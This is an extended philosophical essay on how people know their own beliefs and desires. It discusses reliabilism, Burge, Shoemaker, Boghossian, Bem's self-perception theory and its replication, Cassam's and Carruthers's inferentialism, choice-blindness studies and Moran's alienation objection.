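Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, states the core of Alvin Goldman's 1976 theory. A true belief is knowledge if and only if a reliable cognitive process produces it, and a process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs. So Nora knows that she believes Sacramento is the capital if and only if she does believe it, she believes that she does, and the process that produced the second belief tends to produce true beliefs. It doesn't matter what she could say in support of that belief. Whether a process tends to produce true beliefs depends on what it would do in other cases as well as what it has done so far, so a run of lucky guesses does not make guessing reliable.

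It is not always clear which process to assess. Suppose Kate's self-ascriptions are right nineteen times out of twenty overall, but only half the time when they concern her family. Suppose also that she correctly judges that she believes her brother is selfish. Whether that judgment counts as knowledge depends on whether we assess all her self-ascriptions or only those about her family. Nagel mentions this as a worry about reliabilism in general, but it is especially awkward for self-knowledge because people seem to be much better at some self-ascriptions than at others.

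Reliability also does not explain why people know so many of their own attitudes. Wright and colleagues describe ordinary self-knowledge as immediate, authoritative and salient. It is authoritative because a person who thinks she has an attitude probably does have it, and salient because a person who has an attitude can be expected to know that she has it. A process that registered one belief in a hundred and never made a mistake would be perfectly reliable, but a person who depended on it would know very little of what she believed. To explain why Nora can answer almost any question about her beliefs, a reliabilist has to add that the process registers most of her beliefs when she is asked about them.

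Armstrong's scanner and the monitoring mechanism of Nichols and Stich can both meet the reliabilist condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armstrong called introspection "a mere flow of information or beliefs", and such a flow gives the person no ground she could consider. So by Peacocke's standard, the scanner account is an account of self-knowledge without reasons, even though Boghossian counts a scanner as inner observation. Its defenders therefore have to answer objections to both reliabilism and inner sense.

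The usual test case is Sam the clairvoyant, whose belief about the President seems unreasonable even though his power is reliable. It probably seems unreasonable largely because he ignores the news reports and scientific results. A reliabilist can add that a belief is not justified if the believer disregards good evidence against it, or against his way of forming it. Sam's belief is then unjustified, while Nora's self-ascription meets this condition because she has no evidence that she is bad at telling what she believes.

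But BonJour, who devised the original example, also describes a clairvoyant, Amanda, who has no contrary evidence. Accurate beliefs occur to her "spontaneously and forcefully", and she accepts them. She has never checked whether they are true, and nobody has told her. BonJour still thinks she is irrational, because as far as she can tell these beliefs are no better than hunches. Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp has a tiny thermometer in his head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He doesn't know that a surgeon put it there, and he accepts the thoughts without checking an ordinary thermometer. One day he correctly thinks it is 104 degrees, but Lehrer says he surely does not know this.

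Goldman agreed that Amanda and Truetemp seem to lack knowledge, but he explained the impression away. He suggested that people assess a belief by comparing how it was formed with familiar good examples, such as seeing, and bad ones, such as wishful thinking. Clairvoyance resembles none of the good examples, so it seems bad to us even when it is reliable. Nagel finds this explanation incomplete, because a method that resembles neither kind of example should leave us with no opinion.

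Nagel answers that these people do not form their beliefs reliably, even though the stories stipulate that they do. The device gives Truetemp a thought about the temperature, but he believes it only once he accepts it. Accepting whatever puzzling thoughts come to mind is a bad way to form beliefs, even if those thoughts happen to be accurate. If Nagel is right, a reliabilist can agree that Truetemp does not know the temperature.

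This reply fits self-ascription fairly well. The monitoring mechanism puts *I believe that Sacramento is the capital* directly into Nora's Belief Box, so she believes it without first considering whether to accept it. If the sentence instead kept running through her head and she wondered whether to accept it, as someone might with a therapist's suggestion, she would be more like Truetemp and would seem to need a reason.

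Nora, unlike Amanda, has also had many chances to find out that she is reliable, since she usually acts as her self-ascriptions would lead us to expect. That may be why nobody hesitates to credit her with self-knowledge. But a reliabilist cannot say that she knows what she believes *because* she has this record, since the record would then be her reason. A child who has only just learned the word "believe" has no such record, yet it seems natural to say that he knows he believes the dog is outside.

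Internalists will reply that a belief can form smoothly and still be unreasonable, and they suspect that reliabilism merely postpones a regress of reasons. According to the lecture notes, Peacocke's main objection was that if reliabilism is false of knowledge in general, it would be odd for it to be true of self-knowledge alone. This objection doesn't affect Goldman, who accepts reliabilism generally. Even someone who rejects reliabilism about perception might have grounds for accepting it about self-knowledge, because visual experience can supply a reason to believe that a cup is there, and Nora has nothing comparable for her belief about Sacramento. But anyone who makes this exception has to explain why it shouldn't also cover Amanda's beliefs.

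### Burge's self-verifying judgements

In 1988 Burge proposed an account of self-knowledge that appeals to neither reasons nor a reliable mechanism. He started from Descartes's "I am thinking", which is true whenever anyone thinks it, and extended this point to judgements about what one is thinking.

Suppose that Nora judges, "I am thinking that writing requires concentration." "Thinking" here means only having the proposition in mind, whether or not one accepts it. Nora cannot make the judgement without having that proposition in mind, so making the judgement makes it true. She need not inspect the thought or know what determines its content. This holds even for S, the unwitting traveller between Earth and Twin Earth, because whatever concept he has on a given day occurs both in his thought and in his judgement about it. Burge called knowledge of this kind basic self-knowledge.

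Now suppose she judges, "I *believe* that writing requires concentration." She must still have the proposition in mind, but she need not believe it. She might be a fluent writer who has read the sentence in so many manuals that she assumes she agrees with it, when everything else about her suggests that she thinks writing is easy. The judgement "I desire that writing require concentration" can also be false, since making it does not involve wanting anything.

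Boghossian, who makes this objection in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, extends it to passing states such as fear. Nobody can become frightened just by judging that she is, so the judgement cannot contain the fear in the way that a judgement about a current thought contains that thought. Nora could also be wrong if she judges that she *just now* thought that writing requires concentration, even if only an instant has passed. Boghossian regards knowing what one has just thought as the central case of self-knowledge. Burge limited his claim to what a person is currently thinking, so none of this refutes him. But his account doesn't explain how Nora knows her standing belief about Sacramento, or how Katherine knows whether she wants another child.

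One might also doubt whether a self-verifying judgement is justified, and truth alone is not enough for knowledge. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout raises this doubt about one of Boghossian's own examples of knowledge that has no empirical basis. Kant held that we can experience the world only as containing substances. If he was right, anyone who judges that the world contains substances is correct, but it is not clear why she would be justified. Similarly, if someone correctly guesses the answer to a sum, her answer could not have been false, but she still doesn't know that it is true.

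Burge's judgements have a stronger claim to be knowledge than the guess does. The guesser could easily have produced a false answer by the same method, but "I am thinking that ..." is true whatever proposition completes it. A reliabilist will therefore count these judgements as knowledge. An internalist may prefer to say that Nora can see, by reflecting on the form of her judgement, that it must be true. But if she relies on that reflection, she has a reason for the judgement.

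Boghossian aimed his argument about memory at Burge in particular. He argued that S never knew what he was thinking, because he cannot tell the next day. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* offers a reply that does not depend on S's losing knowledge overnight. S cannot compare the contents of thoughts he had at different times, but knowing what one is thinking doesn't seem to require this. A person can know that the wall in front of her is green without being able to say whether it is the same green as the wall she saw yesterday.

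In *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, Bar-On gives a more general model of how someone might know something without first recognising what their judgement is about. Suppose Nora reads on a bank teller's screen that an account contains $500 and concludes that she has $500. She might be right about the balance but wrong that the account is hers. But when she judges in the ordinary way that she is sitting down, she does not first discover that *someone* is sitting and then identify that person as herself. She could be wrong about sitting, but she could not have confused herself with her identical twin, so she doesn't need to rule her twin out. Bar-On suggests that we know the contents of our thoughts in a similar way. We do not pick out a thought about water by some mark that distinguishes it from a thought about twater, so we don't need to rule twater out.

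Bar-On intends this as a reply to "deflationists", who say that people cannot sensibly doubt their ordinary self-ascriptions only because these do not express knowledge. The model seems to show that part of a judgement can be knowledge without any recognition behind it. But although Nora needs no basis for thinking that it is *she* who is sitting, her judgement that she is *sitting* does have a basis, in information from her muscles and sense of balance. In "I am thinking that writing requires concentration", self-verification can take the place of such information, but "I believe that Sacramento is the capital" would need a different substitute.

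### Shoemaker's constitutive thesis

Shoemaker developed his proposal from his argument against self-blindness, and he meant it to cover standing beliefs. He held that, for a rational being with the concept of belief, part of believing something is believing that one believes it. If he is right, Nora does not need a scanner to get from her belief about Sacramento to her belief about herself, because having the first includes having the second.

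He explained how this could be true by using functionalism, the theory that a mental state's causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. Someone who believes that she believes Sacramento is the capital says yes when a tourist asks her if it is, objects when a friend tells her "You think it's Los Angeles", and gives her own opinion as her reason for a bet. Nora will do all of this anyway if she believes that Sacramento is the capital, is rational and understands what believing is. On a functionalist view, that is enough for her to believe that she believes it. Similarly, Luis becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, and nothing further has to happen to him.

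The thesis explains salience, which the reliabilist had to add separately. It also seems to imply that Nora has infinitely many beliefs about herself. If believing that Sacramento is the capital includes believing that she believes it, the same reasoning applies to that second belief, and so on. Functionalists can accept the first few steps, since on their view having an extra belief requires little. Nora already believes that 1,001 is greater than 1,000, although she has probably never thought about it. After a few more steps, hardly anyone could follow the sentence that expresses the belief, so defenders should limit the thesis to thoughts the person is able to have.

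Other philosophers hold that taking oneself to believe something can be part of what makes it true that one does. Wright (2012), in *Knowledge of our own minds and meanings*, defends a constitutive view that he calls "deflationary". He allows that the thoughts behind people's sincere statements about their own minds have features that explain why those statements are authoritative, but says that these features are "not properties of epistemic provenance at all", meaning that the authority does not come from how the person arrived at the thoughts.

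Peacocke objected that constitutive views leave beliefs about oneself groundless. Zimmerman (2006), in *Basic Self-Knowledge*, replies that Peacocke's arguments apply to reliabilism and not to constitutive views as such. He argues that a functionalist account of what makes a belief directly accessible to its owner lets a constitutive view avoid reliabilism. If he is right, Nora's position is quite different from Amanda's, because Amanda has no access to whatever makes her clairvoyant beliefs true. But then it is also doubtful that the constitutive thesis belongs under Peacocke's label.

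### Whether self-knowledge is a cognitive achievement

Boghossian calls knowledge a "cognitive achievement" if a person can get it only by observing something or by inferring it from what she has observed. Burge explicitly denied that basic self-knowledge is a cognitive achievement, and Shoemaker's thesis suggests the same about knowledge of one's beliefs. Boghossian thinks self-knowledge has several features that would be surprising if Burge and Shoemaker were right.

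People can decide how much attention to pay to their thoughts and images, just as they can with the things they see. Some adults are better than others at reporting their inner states, and most adults are better than children. Above all, people make mistakes about their own minds and overlook things in them. The only convincing explanation Boghossian knows of is that people are sometimes in a good position to gather the relevant evidence and sometimes not. He finds this ironic, because philosophers since Descartes have been puzzled by self-knowledge on the assumption that it never fails. If it never failed, he says, it would be tempting to conclude that it involved no achievement.

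Boghossian's argument does not count against reliabilism of the kind that Armstrong held. A scanner might work better when the brain devotes more resources to it, it might work better in some people than in others, and it can break down. Boghossian can accept all this, because he would call a scanner a form of observation. But the example weakens his claim that failures show the need for evidence. A dusty thermostat may switch the heating on when the room is already warm, but this doesn't show that it was relying on evidence about the temperature. Similarly, a mistaken self-ascription shows that something can go wrong between an attitude and the belief that one has it, but not that the person had evidence for that belief.

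A defender of the constitutive thesis can also account for attention. Daniel Stoljar holds that a belief is conscious when the person who has it attends to its *content*, and that a rational person who has a conscious belief will, under certain further conditions, believe that she has it. On this account, Nora comes to believe that she has a belief about Sacramento by attending to Sacramento, without gathering evidence about herself. This fits beliefs better than images, which people do seem able to examine more or less closely. It is also unsurprising that children do worse than adults, since Shoemaker's thesis applies only to beings who have the concept of belief. Adults who are especially good at reporting their inner states may just have more words for them.

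In a different reply, which McKinsey endorses, Elizabeth Fricker argues that self-knowledge could be an achievement even if our concepts implied that people generally know their own minds. Sunburn is by definition caused by the sun, but the sun still has to burn the skin. McKinsey imagines that, as part of the meaning of "pain", anyone in pain is justified in believing that she is. Asking why people in pain have this justification would then be pointless, but we could still ask what it consists in, and the answer might describe an achievement. He says that those who deny any achievement have "merely succeeded in hiding the question behind a definition".

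Fricker's reply protects the constitutive thesis but limits what it explains. If Nora's self-knowledge may still be an achievement, then the thesis has not explained how she knows what she believes, and a scanner could turn out to be part of the explanation.

### Error and self-deception

Children's mistakes and differences in skill are thus fairly weak evidence against Shoemaker, but the mistakes of intelligent adults are stronger evidence. A person can be ignorant of a belief she has, or she can think she has a belief she lacks. Kate's mistake about her mother involves both errors. Shoemaker's thesis directly rules out only ignorance, because it concerns what follows from having a belief, not what follows from believing that one has it.

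As part of an argument about critical reasoning, Burge later claimed that judgements about one's own attitudes are immune to "brute error". *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* explains that a judgement has this immunity if it can be wrong only if the person has some cognitive or rational deficiency. Ordinary visual judgements lack this immunity, because someone with perfect eyesight and good sense can mistake a skilful fake for the real thing. Shoemaker could similarly attribute failures of self-knowledge to failures of rationality.

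Kate is a problem for this because she doesn't seem irrational. She listened to an experienced therapist, as people often have good reason to do. Perhaps the defender should say that she accepted his opinion without considering the matter herself. If she had asked herself whether her mother could be relied on, she would have said yes, and would then have known what she thought. This is plausible, but Shoemaker's thesis was supposed to hold of every rational being that has the belief and the relevant concepts, including those who accept a therapist's opinion.

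Self-deception raises a different difficulty. Suppose Luis has lent his brother $2,000. Whenever he thinks about the loan, he judges that his brother will repay him, and he says he believes this. But he already budgets as if the money were gone, and when his brother asks for another loan, Luis makes an excuse not to give it. Does he believe his brother will repay him?

One answer is that Luis believes both that his brother will repay him and that he won't. His self-ascription is then true, but he doesn't know about his second belief. A defender of the constitutive thesis can plausibly blame this on irrationality, since the two beliefs contradict each other. Declan Smithies's account suggests another answer. He holds that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it true when one consciously considers the question. By that standard, Luis believes that his brother will repay him and has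 no hidden belief to the contrary. But his budget and his excuses then need some other explanation, and most of his friends would say that deep down he doesn't believe it.

Critics object that accounts like Smithies's depend on an unusual conception of belief and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, that their standards of rationality may be too high for actual people. If one case of self-deception were enough to make Luis irrational, the thesis might apply to nobody. It would be better to say that he is irrational about the loan but rational about most other things, including Sacramento. But then we need a way to tell whether a person is rational about a subject without checking whether she knows what she believes about it.

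McKinsey finds a similar problem in Akeel Bilgrami's version. Bilgrami claims that when a person acts and thinks as a responsible agent, she has an attitude if and only if she believes she has it. He denies that either the attitude or the belief causes the other, because a cause could fail to have its effect, and we would never accept a mismatch between the two in someone we regarded as fully responsible. Since he allows that people deceive themselves, he sometimes seems to limit the claim to attitudes that lead to responsible action.

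McKinsey argues that this makes half of the claim trivial. Suppose Luis has a belief of the responsible kind that his brother will repay him. Then if Luis believes he has this belief, he does have it, but only because we assumed that he does. The other half, that Luis believes he has it, is not trivial. But it shows at most what it takes to have a belief of the responsible kind, and nothing about belief in general.

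Desires are an even harder case for Shoemaker. Katherine is rational, she knows what it is to want something, and there is no sign that she is deceiving herself. If she has wanted another child for months without realising it, Shoemaker's thesis is false of desires. To defend it, he would have to deny either that she wanted one or that she was fully rational. The reverse thesis does somewhat better. Boghossian mentions, but doubts, the idea that there may be no fact about whether someone is jealous until her judgement that she is jealous makes it so. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether Katherine wants another child until she tells herself that she does. But she reaches that judgement by treating her feelings over the past months as evidence of what she wants.

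## Inference from behaviour, feelings and inner speech

Katherine makes an inference when she treats her feelings as evidence of what she wants. Inferentialists hold that people normally know their own beliefs and desires by inference, though they often infer too quickly to notice. Inferentialists disagree about whether the evidence is only behaviour or also includes private things such as feelings and inner speech.

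Critics of inferentialism usually have Gilbert Ryle in mind. He wrote in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people can find out the same sorts of things about themselves as about others, and that "the methods of finding them out are much the same". If those methods amount to watching what people do, Nora can learn that she believes Sacramento is the capital only by listening to what she tells tourists, which sounds absurd.

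Ryle counted inner speech as evidence, along with outward behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that we "eavesdrop" on our own "silent monologues" as well as on what we say aloud, and he granted that nobody else can overhear the silent ones. So Nora has more evidence about her own mind than Luis does, even if they both use the same method. *The Rylean Theory Theory, or Inferentialism*, a 2015 MIT seminar handout, adds that Ryle's comparison also works in the other direction. When Luis complains about his job, Nora seems to simply hear what he thinks, without working it out from premises about the sounds he is making. If she knows her own mind in a similar way, that knowledge could rest on evidence without her feeling that she is working anything out.

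### Bem's theory and the one-dollar experiment

The social psychologist Daryl Bem named Ryle as a forerunner and turned the idea into an empirical theory, which he called self-perception theory. His 1972 version has two postulates. The first is that people come to know their attitudes and emotions partly by inferring them from their own overt behaviour and its circumstances. The second is that a person whose "internal cues are weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" has to rely on the same evidence as an outside observer. This is more cautious than the view people attribute to Ryle, because Bem says "partly" and applies the second postulate only to the extent that the internal cues fail.

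Bem's best-known evidence came from an experiment that other psychologists had designed to test a different theory. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had male students at Stanford spend half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with spools and emptying it, then another half hour giving 48 pegs a quarter turn each, over and over. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual assistant was unavailable, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was in fact working for the experimenters, that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group did only the tasks. Finally, an interviewer who didn't know which group a student belonged to asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

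The control group's average rating was −0.45. The students who had received $20 gave almost the same average rating, −0.05, but those who had received $1 averaged +1.35, significantly higher than either. So the students who had less reason to say that the tasks were fun rated them as more fun.

Festinger and Carlsmith explained this by cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant tension between things a person knows about himself. A student knows that he was bored and that he has just told someone he had fun. If he was paid twenty dollars, the money explains the lie, so he feels little tension. One dollar is hardly enough to explain it, so a student paid that amount reduces the tension by coming to like the tasks better.

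Bem's explanation does not assume any tension. Someone who watched a student praise the tasks for $20 would learn nothing about what he thought of them, because the money explains the praise. If the student did it for $1, the observer would conclude that he probably meant it. According to Bem, the student paid $1 reasons about himself in the same way, at least implicitly, and concludes that he must have enjoyed the tasks.

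Even if Bem is right, the experiment may not contain an example of self-knowledge. The control group had done the same tasks and on average found them slightly dull, so a student who infers from his behaviour that he enjoyed them is probably wrong. If he does think well of the tasks by the time of the interview, his report of his present opinion is true. But then the inference has given him a new opinion, and we still don't know how he would have found out about the old one.

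The result itself is also less secure than its fame suggests. The experimenters discarded 11 of the original 71 students, which left only 20 in each group. Some had become suspicious, some had refused the money, and two had told the woman that the tasks were really boring. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group. Excluding students who refused to go along with the lie may well have left those who were readier to change their minds.

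Later experimenters mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers et al., 2024) tested this version with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, using a design modelled on a 1983 study. In most of the laboratories, the experimenter told one group of students to write arguments for raising tuition fees at their own university, which hardly any of them wanted. A second group was given the same task but reminded that they were free to refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies. Afterwards all the students rated the fee increase on a scale from 1 to 9.

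On Bem's reasoning, students who write arguments for higher fees when they could have refused should conclude that they are not so opposed to the increase, while students who were told to write them should conclude nothing. Dissonance theory makes the same prediction for different reasons. Yet the students who could have refused gave the increase an average rating of 2.60, and those who were told to write gave it 2.66, a difference well within chance. Writing the arguments did make some difference, since students who wrote about other policies gave an average rating of 2.14.

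Bem's followers might explain that last result by saying that students who find themselves defending higher fees infer that they have some sympathy for them, whether or not they had a choice. Vaidis and colleagues doubt this because the students who defended the increase also reported more discomfort and inner conflict, which self-perception theory doesn't involve. This isn't decisive, since a person can feel conflicted and still draw conclusions from what he does. Moreover, the students who felt most uncomfortable were less favourable to the increase, which doesn't fit dissonance theory very well either. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the students to observe themselves, is that they spent five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees and found some of them convincing.

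Critics of the replication pointed out that even the students who had been told to write felt moderately free to refuse, rating their freedom at 4.44 out of 9 on average. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, concede that this is a reason for caution, though they found nine earlier studies in which the corresponding group felt even freer and researchers still counted the results as evidence for dissonance. The 39 laboratories didn't offer participants $1 or $20, so the replication doesn't directly refute the 1959 result. But it does suggest that people infer their attitudes from what they freely do less reliably than Bem's readers have assumed, so philosophers need better evidence to show that we know our attitudes from our behaviour.

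### What Katherine has to explain

Bem's second postulate allows that some people's internal cues are strong and clear. Krista Lawlor's *Knowing What One Wants* (2009) is about how such cues could give a person knowledge. These cues, which she calls internal promptings, include feelings, images, passing thoughts and inner speech. On her account, a person comes to know what she wants by asking what is causing her promptings, much as a doctor asks what is causing a rash.

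Katherine has several promptings to explain. None of them settles the question, because each could have some other cause.

| What Katherine notices | What might cause it if she doesn't want another child |
| --- | --- |
| She lingers over the memory of holding a newborn | She misses the time when her son was small |
| She feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy | She envies the attention, or something else in the acquaintance's life |
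| The words "have another" go through her mind as she stands by her son's crib | She is daydreaming |
| She feels happy when she imagines a baby in her arms | It is a pleasant thing to imagine, like living by the sea |
| She feels at ease when she says "I want another child" | She is relieved to have an answer |

The hypothesis that she wants another child would explain all five, which is the main point in its favour. Most of the alternatives explain only one each, and it would be a coincidence if several of them were true at once. Nostalgia is the exception, because missing her son's infancy could explain the memory, the words by the crib and perhaps even the envy. So Katherine needs evidence that would distinguish wanting another child from missing her son's infancy. She might imagine the next few years in more detail, with a baby who isn't her son waking her at four in the morning, and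 see whether the idea still attracts her.

There is some evidence that people can detect motives they were not conscious of by vividly imagining a future situation and attending to how it would make them feel. Timothy Wilson and Elizabeth Dunn draw this conclusion from an earlier experiment, in a review cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia. Saying something aloud can have a similar effect. In an example of Quassim Cassam's, a waiter asks whether you would like a drink before dinner, and you order champagne. As soon as you say it, you realise that you want a vodka martini. You might have changed your mind, but you might also have learned from your reaction what you wanted all along.

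Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Cassam on inferentialism*, mention in passing another interpretation of both examples. Katherine's promptings may be evidence about what she *should* want. If imagining a baby makes her happy, that is some reason to think that having one would too, and so a reason to want one. She would then be forming a desire rather than discovering it. Lawlor's description counts somewhat against this, because Katherine feels that there is already a fact about what she wants and that she is having trouble finding it. But people sometimes feel that way while making up their minds, and the listed promptings don't rule out that Katherine is doing so.

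Lawlor regards inference from promptings, which is how Katherine finds out what she wants, as one routine method among others. She thinks it plausible that some desires are so simple that anyone who has them knows it. Cassam, by contrast, holds that inference is the normal source of self-knowledge.

### Cassam's case for inferentialism

In *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, a chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), Cassam describes how he thinks people usually come to know their standing attitudes. A person has access to some evidence that she has an attitude, takes it to be evidence of that attitude (at least in her own case), and concludes that she has the attitude. If the evidence is good enough and the inference is sound, she knows that she has it.

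The link is what Cassam calls an implicit theory of mind. For Katherine, it might be the assumption that people who are happy when they imagine having something often want it. She has probably never put this into words, and Cassam thinks she doesn't need to, since relying on it takes only the abilities of a normal adult. The MIT handout distinguishes a general theory of how minds work from a person's theory of her own mind, and both seem relevant here. If Katherine knows that she gets sentimental about almost anything when she is tired, she should give less weight to what she feels at bedtime.

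Like Bem, Cassam counts behaviour as evidence of our own beliefs and desires. He also counts judgements, dreams, inner speech and passing feelings. For instance, someone might say she believes the government will win the next election and notice that the words don't feel true. How it feels to state the belief can be evidence about whether she has it, even though a belief isn't a feeling.

Cassam offers three arguments for this view. The argument by elimination starts from Boghossian's three options. Cassam rejects observation and "nothing", and doesn't consider scepticism about self-knowledge a serious option, so he concludes that people know their attitudes by inference. He rejects "nothing" because he agrees with Boghossian that self-knowledge is a cognitive achievement. He argues that Armstrong's scanner wouldn't give us anything like perception, because it would make self-knowledge like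 clairvoyance. A person who sees the President is aware of him and has made at least the small effort of looking, but neither is true of a clairvoyant.

Byrne and Paul reply that this only shows the list of options was too short. If a scanner isn't a kind of observation, it belongs on the list as a fourth option, and Cassam has to eliminate it separately. He could do so by arguing that clairvoyants don't have knowledge, but reliabilists will not accept this without much more argument. So the argument by elimination should mainly convince people who already think a belief needs reasons behind it.

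The argument by example is about Katherine, and the obvious objection is that she isn't typical. Cassam has two main replies. The first is that Katherine may differ only in degree from someone who "just knows" that she is thirsty. Perhaps both infer what they want, and only Katherine has to work at it. (This depends on whether the other person's thinking, which is so quick that she doesn't notice it, is really an inference.) The second is that many apparent counterexamples have nothing to do with self-knowledge. For example, saying "I'd like something cool to drink" is a way of ordering a drink.

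The second answer correctly describes what people are doing when they say such things, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. The customer who orders a drink presumably also knows that she wants one. If a friend asked, "Do you really want that, or are you just being polite?", she could usually answer immediately, and this time she would be talking about herself.

Cassam has more difficulty explaining how we know our ordinary beliefs than how we know that we are thirsty. Byrne and Paul give the example of knowing that one believes that Griffin is six. Most people have no dreams, pangs or fantasies about Griffin's age. Nora also feels nothing in particular about Sacramento, and when the tourist asks her, her only thought may be that Sacramento is the capital. If Cassam says that this thought is her evidence, his explanation depends on whether she can infer that she believes something from the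 fact that she judges it to be true. It makes no use of the kind of rich evidence that made Katherine's case convincing.

The argument by experiment relies on Bem and the students who took $1. Cassam used self-perception theory mainly to show that relying on one's own behaviour is neither absurd nor especially rare. He never claimed that the theory or the experiment proved inferentialism, and he noted that the theory is controversial among psychologists. Even after the replication, he seems right that relying on one's own behaviour isn't absurd, since a person can notice that she never calls a certain friend and conclude that she doesn't much like him. How often people do this is an empirical question that the dollar experiment can't settle.

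Inferentialism also limits how privileged and peculiar our access to our own beliefs and desires can be. Suppose Katherine's best friend, Melissa, wonders whether Katherine wants another child. Melissa can go only on what Katherine says and does, while Katherine also has her feelings and daydreams. On Cassam's view, their access differs no more deeply than this, since both infer what Katherine wants. Katherine's access is privileged in Byrne's undemanding sense, because she usually has more evidence than Melissa. It is peculiar only in that she has some of the evidence first-hand, and she can share even that evidence by describing it. Many philosophers want a sharper difference, but Cassam doubts that there is one and says that the everyday conception of self-knowledge could be mistaken.

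### Carruthers and the interpretation of one's own thoughts

Cassam's account is about standing attitudes, but Carruthers thinks people have to interpret even the judgements and decisions they are making at the moment. He calls his account the Interpretive Sensory Access theory. It is "sensory" because people have access to their own thinking only through the channels they use to find out what others are thinking, and "interpretive" because what comes through those channels doesn't by itself reveal a judgement or decision.

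Suppose Nora stands on an empty railway platform and says to herself, "I'd better take the bus." According to Carruthers, she decides unconsciously, and the silent sentence is only evidence of her decision, though most people would say she is aware of deciding. Her mindreading system, which she also uses to understand other people, receives the sentence along with the sight of the empty platform, any mental images she has and her feeling of irritation. It combines these with stored information about her circumstances and recent behaviour. It then interprets the sentence much as it would if someone else had said it, and produces the belief that she is deciding to take the bus. This happens so fast that she thinks she was directly aware of the decision.

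Cassam argues that people have to interpret their own inner speech, even though they rarely wonder what they mean. In *Knowing Your Evidence*, the next chapter of his book, he imagines Katherine folding her son's clothes and saying to herself, "I want another one." Out of context, this could be about a biscuit. She knows at once that it is about a child, but only because of what she has been doing and thinking about. He also borrows an example from Eric Schwitzgebel, which shows that having words in one's head, even with a feeling of assent, isn't the same as judging that they are true. A philosophy student recites an obscure sentence of Kant's to himself and feels that he agrees with it, but he hasn't judged that it is true, because he doesn't really understand it.

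These examples make it plausible that inner speech can need interpretation, but they don't show that people are never aware of a judgement without interpreting something. The MIT handout records an objection along these lines. Carruthers accepts that the brain makes images and inner speech available to many of its systems at once, which psychologists call global broadcasting, and the objection is that it could broadcast judgements and decisions too. He answers that there is no evidence that it does. He would also say that his theory is more economical, since we know that people have a system for reading other minds, and it would be surprising if they never turned it on themselves. That is a reason to expect some self-interpretation, but a weaker reason to think that there is no other way of knowing one's own thoughts, especially if a monitoring mechanism is as easy to build as Nichols and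 Stich suppose.

Besides disagreeing about how much needs interpreting, the two inferentialists disagree about how people know their standing attitudes. Carruthers assumes that they know them by way of their current thoughts. Cassam denies this, because he thinks a person can infer a standing attitude directly from her behaviour. On the MIT handout's account of Carruthers, the mindreading system can access images and feelings without interpretation. Cassam thinks that Katherine has to interpret even the feeling she calls a yearning for another child, which raises the question of where interpretation begins.

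They also differ about why the results count as knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia classifies Carruthers as an externalist about justification, who holds, roughly, that a self-ascription is knowledge because the mindreading system is reliable. So from Nora's own standpoint, his system isn't very different from Armstrong's scanner. Lawlor and Cassam instead appeal to evidence that the person can consider for herself.

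### Mistakes that people don't notice

Carruthers's appeal to confabulation depends on experiments in which people misreport their own minds without realising it.

In Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why, they cited quality. Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this and similar studies that people's reports were too inaccurate to suggest any generally reliable introspective access. But the shoppers were mistaken only about why they preferred a pair, not about which pair they preferred. Wilson later withdrew part of the conclusion, writing in a 2002 book quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia that people do have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious, and that the original argument "was wrong about such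 cases".

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues came closer to testing whether people know what they prefer. In a 2005 experiment, they showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but on some trials he used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. People caught at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred the face in front of them, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen didn't have. The researchers call this choice blindness. In a similar 2012 study, they secretly reversed some of the statements in a survey of moral opinions after people had rated them. Many then argued for the opposite of the opinion they had marked a few minutes earlier.

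These people's mistakes were about something closer to an attitude than the shoppers' mistakes were. But the experiments tested whether people could remember and recognise a choice after receiving convincing evidence that they had chosen otherwise. A slight preference between two strangers' faces is easy to forget or reverse. Someone who sees on her own survey form that she apparently agreed with a statement might reasonably think of reasons for it, and might even come to agree with it. She could then be right about what she thinks now and wrong only about what she thought before.

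Choice blindness gives Carruthers limited support. It shows that people interpret themselves in the light of outside evidence, sometimes get it wrong, and can't always tell that they are interpreting. That should make us distrust the feeling of just knowing. But Nora's belief about Sacramento is firm and long-standing, and sleight of hand probably couldn't convince her that she thinks the capital is Fresno.

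### Whether inferred self-knowledge is alienated

Richard Moran's objection in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) would apply even if people always inferred their attitudes correctly. He thinks that someone who can learn what she believes only by assessing evidence about herself doesn't have ordinary self-knowledge. She treats her belief as she would another person's, and is therefore alienated from it.

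The worry is clearest when evidence about what a person believes conflicts with what he takes to be true. Luis judges that his brother will repay the loan, but he budgets as if the money were gone. If he notices this and infers that he really believes his brother won't pay, he may be right about himself. But he still thinks the money is coming, so he can report the belief without being able to endorse it. He has to regard it as a mistake, just as he would if it were somebody else's.

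In *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, Cassam replies that inference makes this kind of alienation possible but not inevitable. When Katherine infers from her feelings and dreams that she wants another child, she can still recognise the desire as her own. She may do so more readily because the desire runs through so much of her life. She can also ask whether having another child would be a good idea, and might change her mind as a result.

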